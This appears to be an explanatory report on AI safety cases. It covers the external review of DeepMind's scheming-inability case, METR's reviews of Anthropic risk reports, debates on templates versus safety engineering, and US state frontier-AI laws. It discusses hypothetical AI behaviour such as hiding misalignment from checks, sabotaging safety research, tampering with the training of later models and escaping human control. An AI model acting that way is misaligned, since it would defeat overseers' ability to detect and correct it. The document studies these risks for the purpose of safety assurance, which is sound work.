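*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this argument using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, then checked its logic and worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case is inadequate. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and was able to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

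The reviewers found several basic parts missing.

| Missing part | What the reviewers could not tell |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it only as research |
| System definition | Whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails |
| Setting | Which staff would use it, for what, and under what oversight; Google has about 185,000 employees |
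| Risk target | What counts as "severe harm", and how much risk of it is acceptable |
| Limits on validity | Which observed behaviour would make the case invalid |

To continue, the reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills 100 to 1,000 people or causes thousands of casualties. A regulator would be unlikely to accept a safety case from a taxi company that left its reviewers to define "unreasonable risk".

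The lack of limits on validity is more serious here than in the taxi company's case, because AI developers are working to improve some of the abilities that, according to DeepMind's argument, models lack. They do so because an AI that understands its situation is more useful. The case could set a limit by, for example, lapsing once a model passes a certain number of the tests or gains long-term memory.

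The first half of the argument also had weak support. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with the necessary access made a change that ordinary checks failed to stop, and no stealth was required.

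The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its case concerns deliberate harm. But if an honest mistake can get through the checks and do this much damage, a deliberate change that looks like one might too.

For the second half, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They judged the evidence on situational awareness the same way. They declined to put numbers on these judgements because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

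They held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do. One round of comments took them about four months of work in total. They note that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further.

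### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and has asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review parts of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", that only Anthropic's staff could use. The section on misalignment rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from "very low" in the previous report, and supports this rating with eight numbered claims.

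The first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, matters most. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. Several later claims depend on Anthropic not having seen severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if Anthropic would have seen such misalignment had it existed.

Finding no signs of misalignment is weaker evidence of safety if the model can hide them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and Anthropic checks for signs of this and finds none. If its checks would catch a misaligned model 95% of the time, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.6%. If the model can hide well enough that the checks would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

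Monitoring can also miss incidents that nobody is hiding. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for the cyber incidents and found three of the four. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public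 version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. It agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), again partly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it found several subclaims weak. Some of METR's confidence came from the model having already been in public use for weeks.

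METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

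METR has therefore repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion for reasons that were not in Anthropic's own argument. Those reasons are sound but will not last. Limited capability offers less reassurance with each new model, and a model that only staff can use, such as Model 2, has no record of public use.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore cannot check most of the reasons for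 METR's conclusion.

### Whether a risk report is a safety case

The misalignment section of Anthropic's report has many of the parts of a safety case. It covers particular models and describes how people use them. It lists eight routes to catastrophic harm, such as sabotaging safety research or tampering with the training of later models, and includes a claim that this list is sufficient, which Bloomfield and Rushby would call a sideclaim. It also states its limitations and describes the company's monitoring. Anthropic included a review by Claude, but that review provides little assurance if the claim about covert capabilities is wrong.

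The weakest part is the link between the rating and a decision, because "low" is not an acceptance criterion. The rating has already risen once, and readers need to know how far it could rise before Anthropic would stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that the company's current policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

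The section has the form of a safety case, but a safety case must also be compelling, and METR did not find this one compelling.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for outsiders to verify such cases. AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Anthropic's claims have a clear structure, but "somewhat unlikely" is hard to refute, whereas anyone with a test track and a tape measure can test the taxi company's claim that its cars stop within 36 feet.

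### Templates or safety engineering

Researchers disagree about how to improve these cases. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases assume clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, while the behaviour of modern AI changes with its instructions, tools and updates. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and offer reusable templates, including one for systems that change after the case is written. Templates save time and make it easier to compare cases and spot missing parts.

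Feakins and colleagues think the bigger problem is how little AI developers have taken from established safety engineering. Advocates cite the success of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, which is a reason to use them for AI only if developers also adopt the methods behind that success. Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. A developer that trains a model and then argues it is safe because tests found nothing wrong has skipped most of the safety engineering.

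This is a strong criticism, and the DeepMind reviewers argue similarly in a counter-case that tests of a model cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation and its processes. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers can calculate a wing's strength from its design, whereas nobody can reliably predict a large model's capabilities from its training plan. A model's safety case therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model than an aircraft's does on test flights. Developers can still record earlier decisions as evidence, such as which dangerous material they removed from the training data and why.

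Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they criticise Clymer and colleagues for recommending "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. They object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. However, the counter-cases against DeepMind serve much the same purpose and exposed real weaknesses.

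The two approaches are compatible if developers use templates only for the layout. A developer can follow a template to define the system and set a risk target, but still has to identify the hazards of the particular model. Copying the hazards from someone else's case would produce the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three US states regulate the companies that build the most capable models, and their laws rely more on published safety frameworks than on safety cases. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026, describe the main requirements.

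| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | For developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue: published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
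| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

Unlike the DeepMind case, California's law defines catastrophic risk by scale, as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But a developer can publish a sensible framework without publicly arguing that a particular model is safe.

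Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework could approve a company whose framework sets weak thresholds. Auditors also need enough access. METR needed non-public data to judge Anthropic's models in November, and an auditor limited to published documents would not have had that data.
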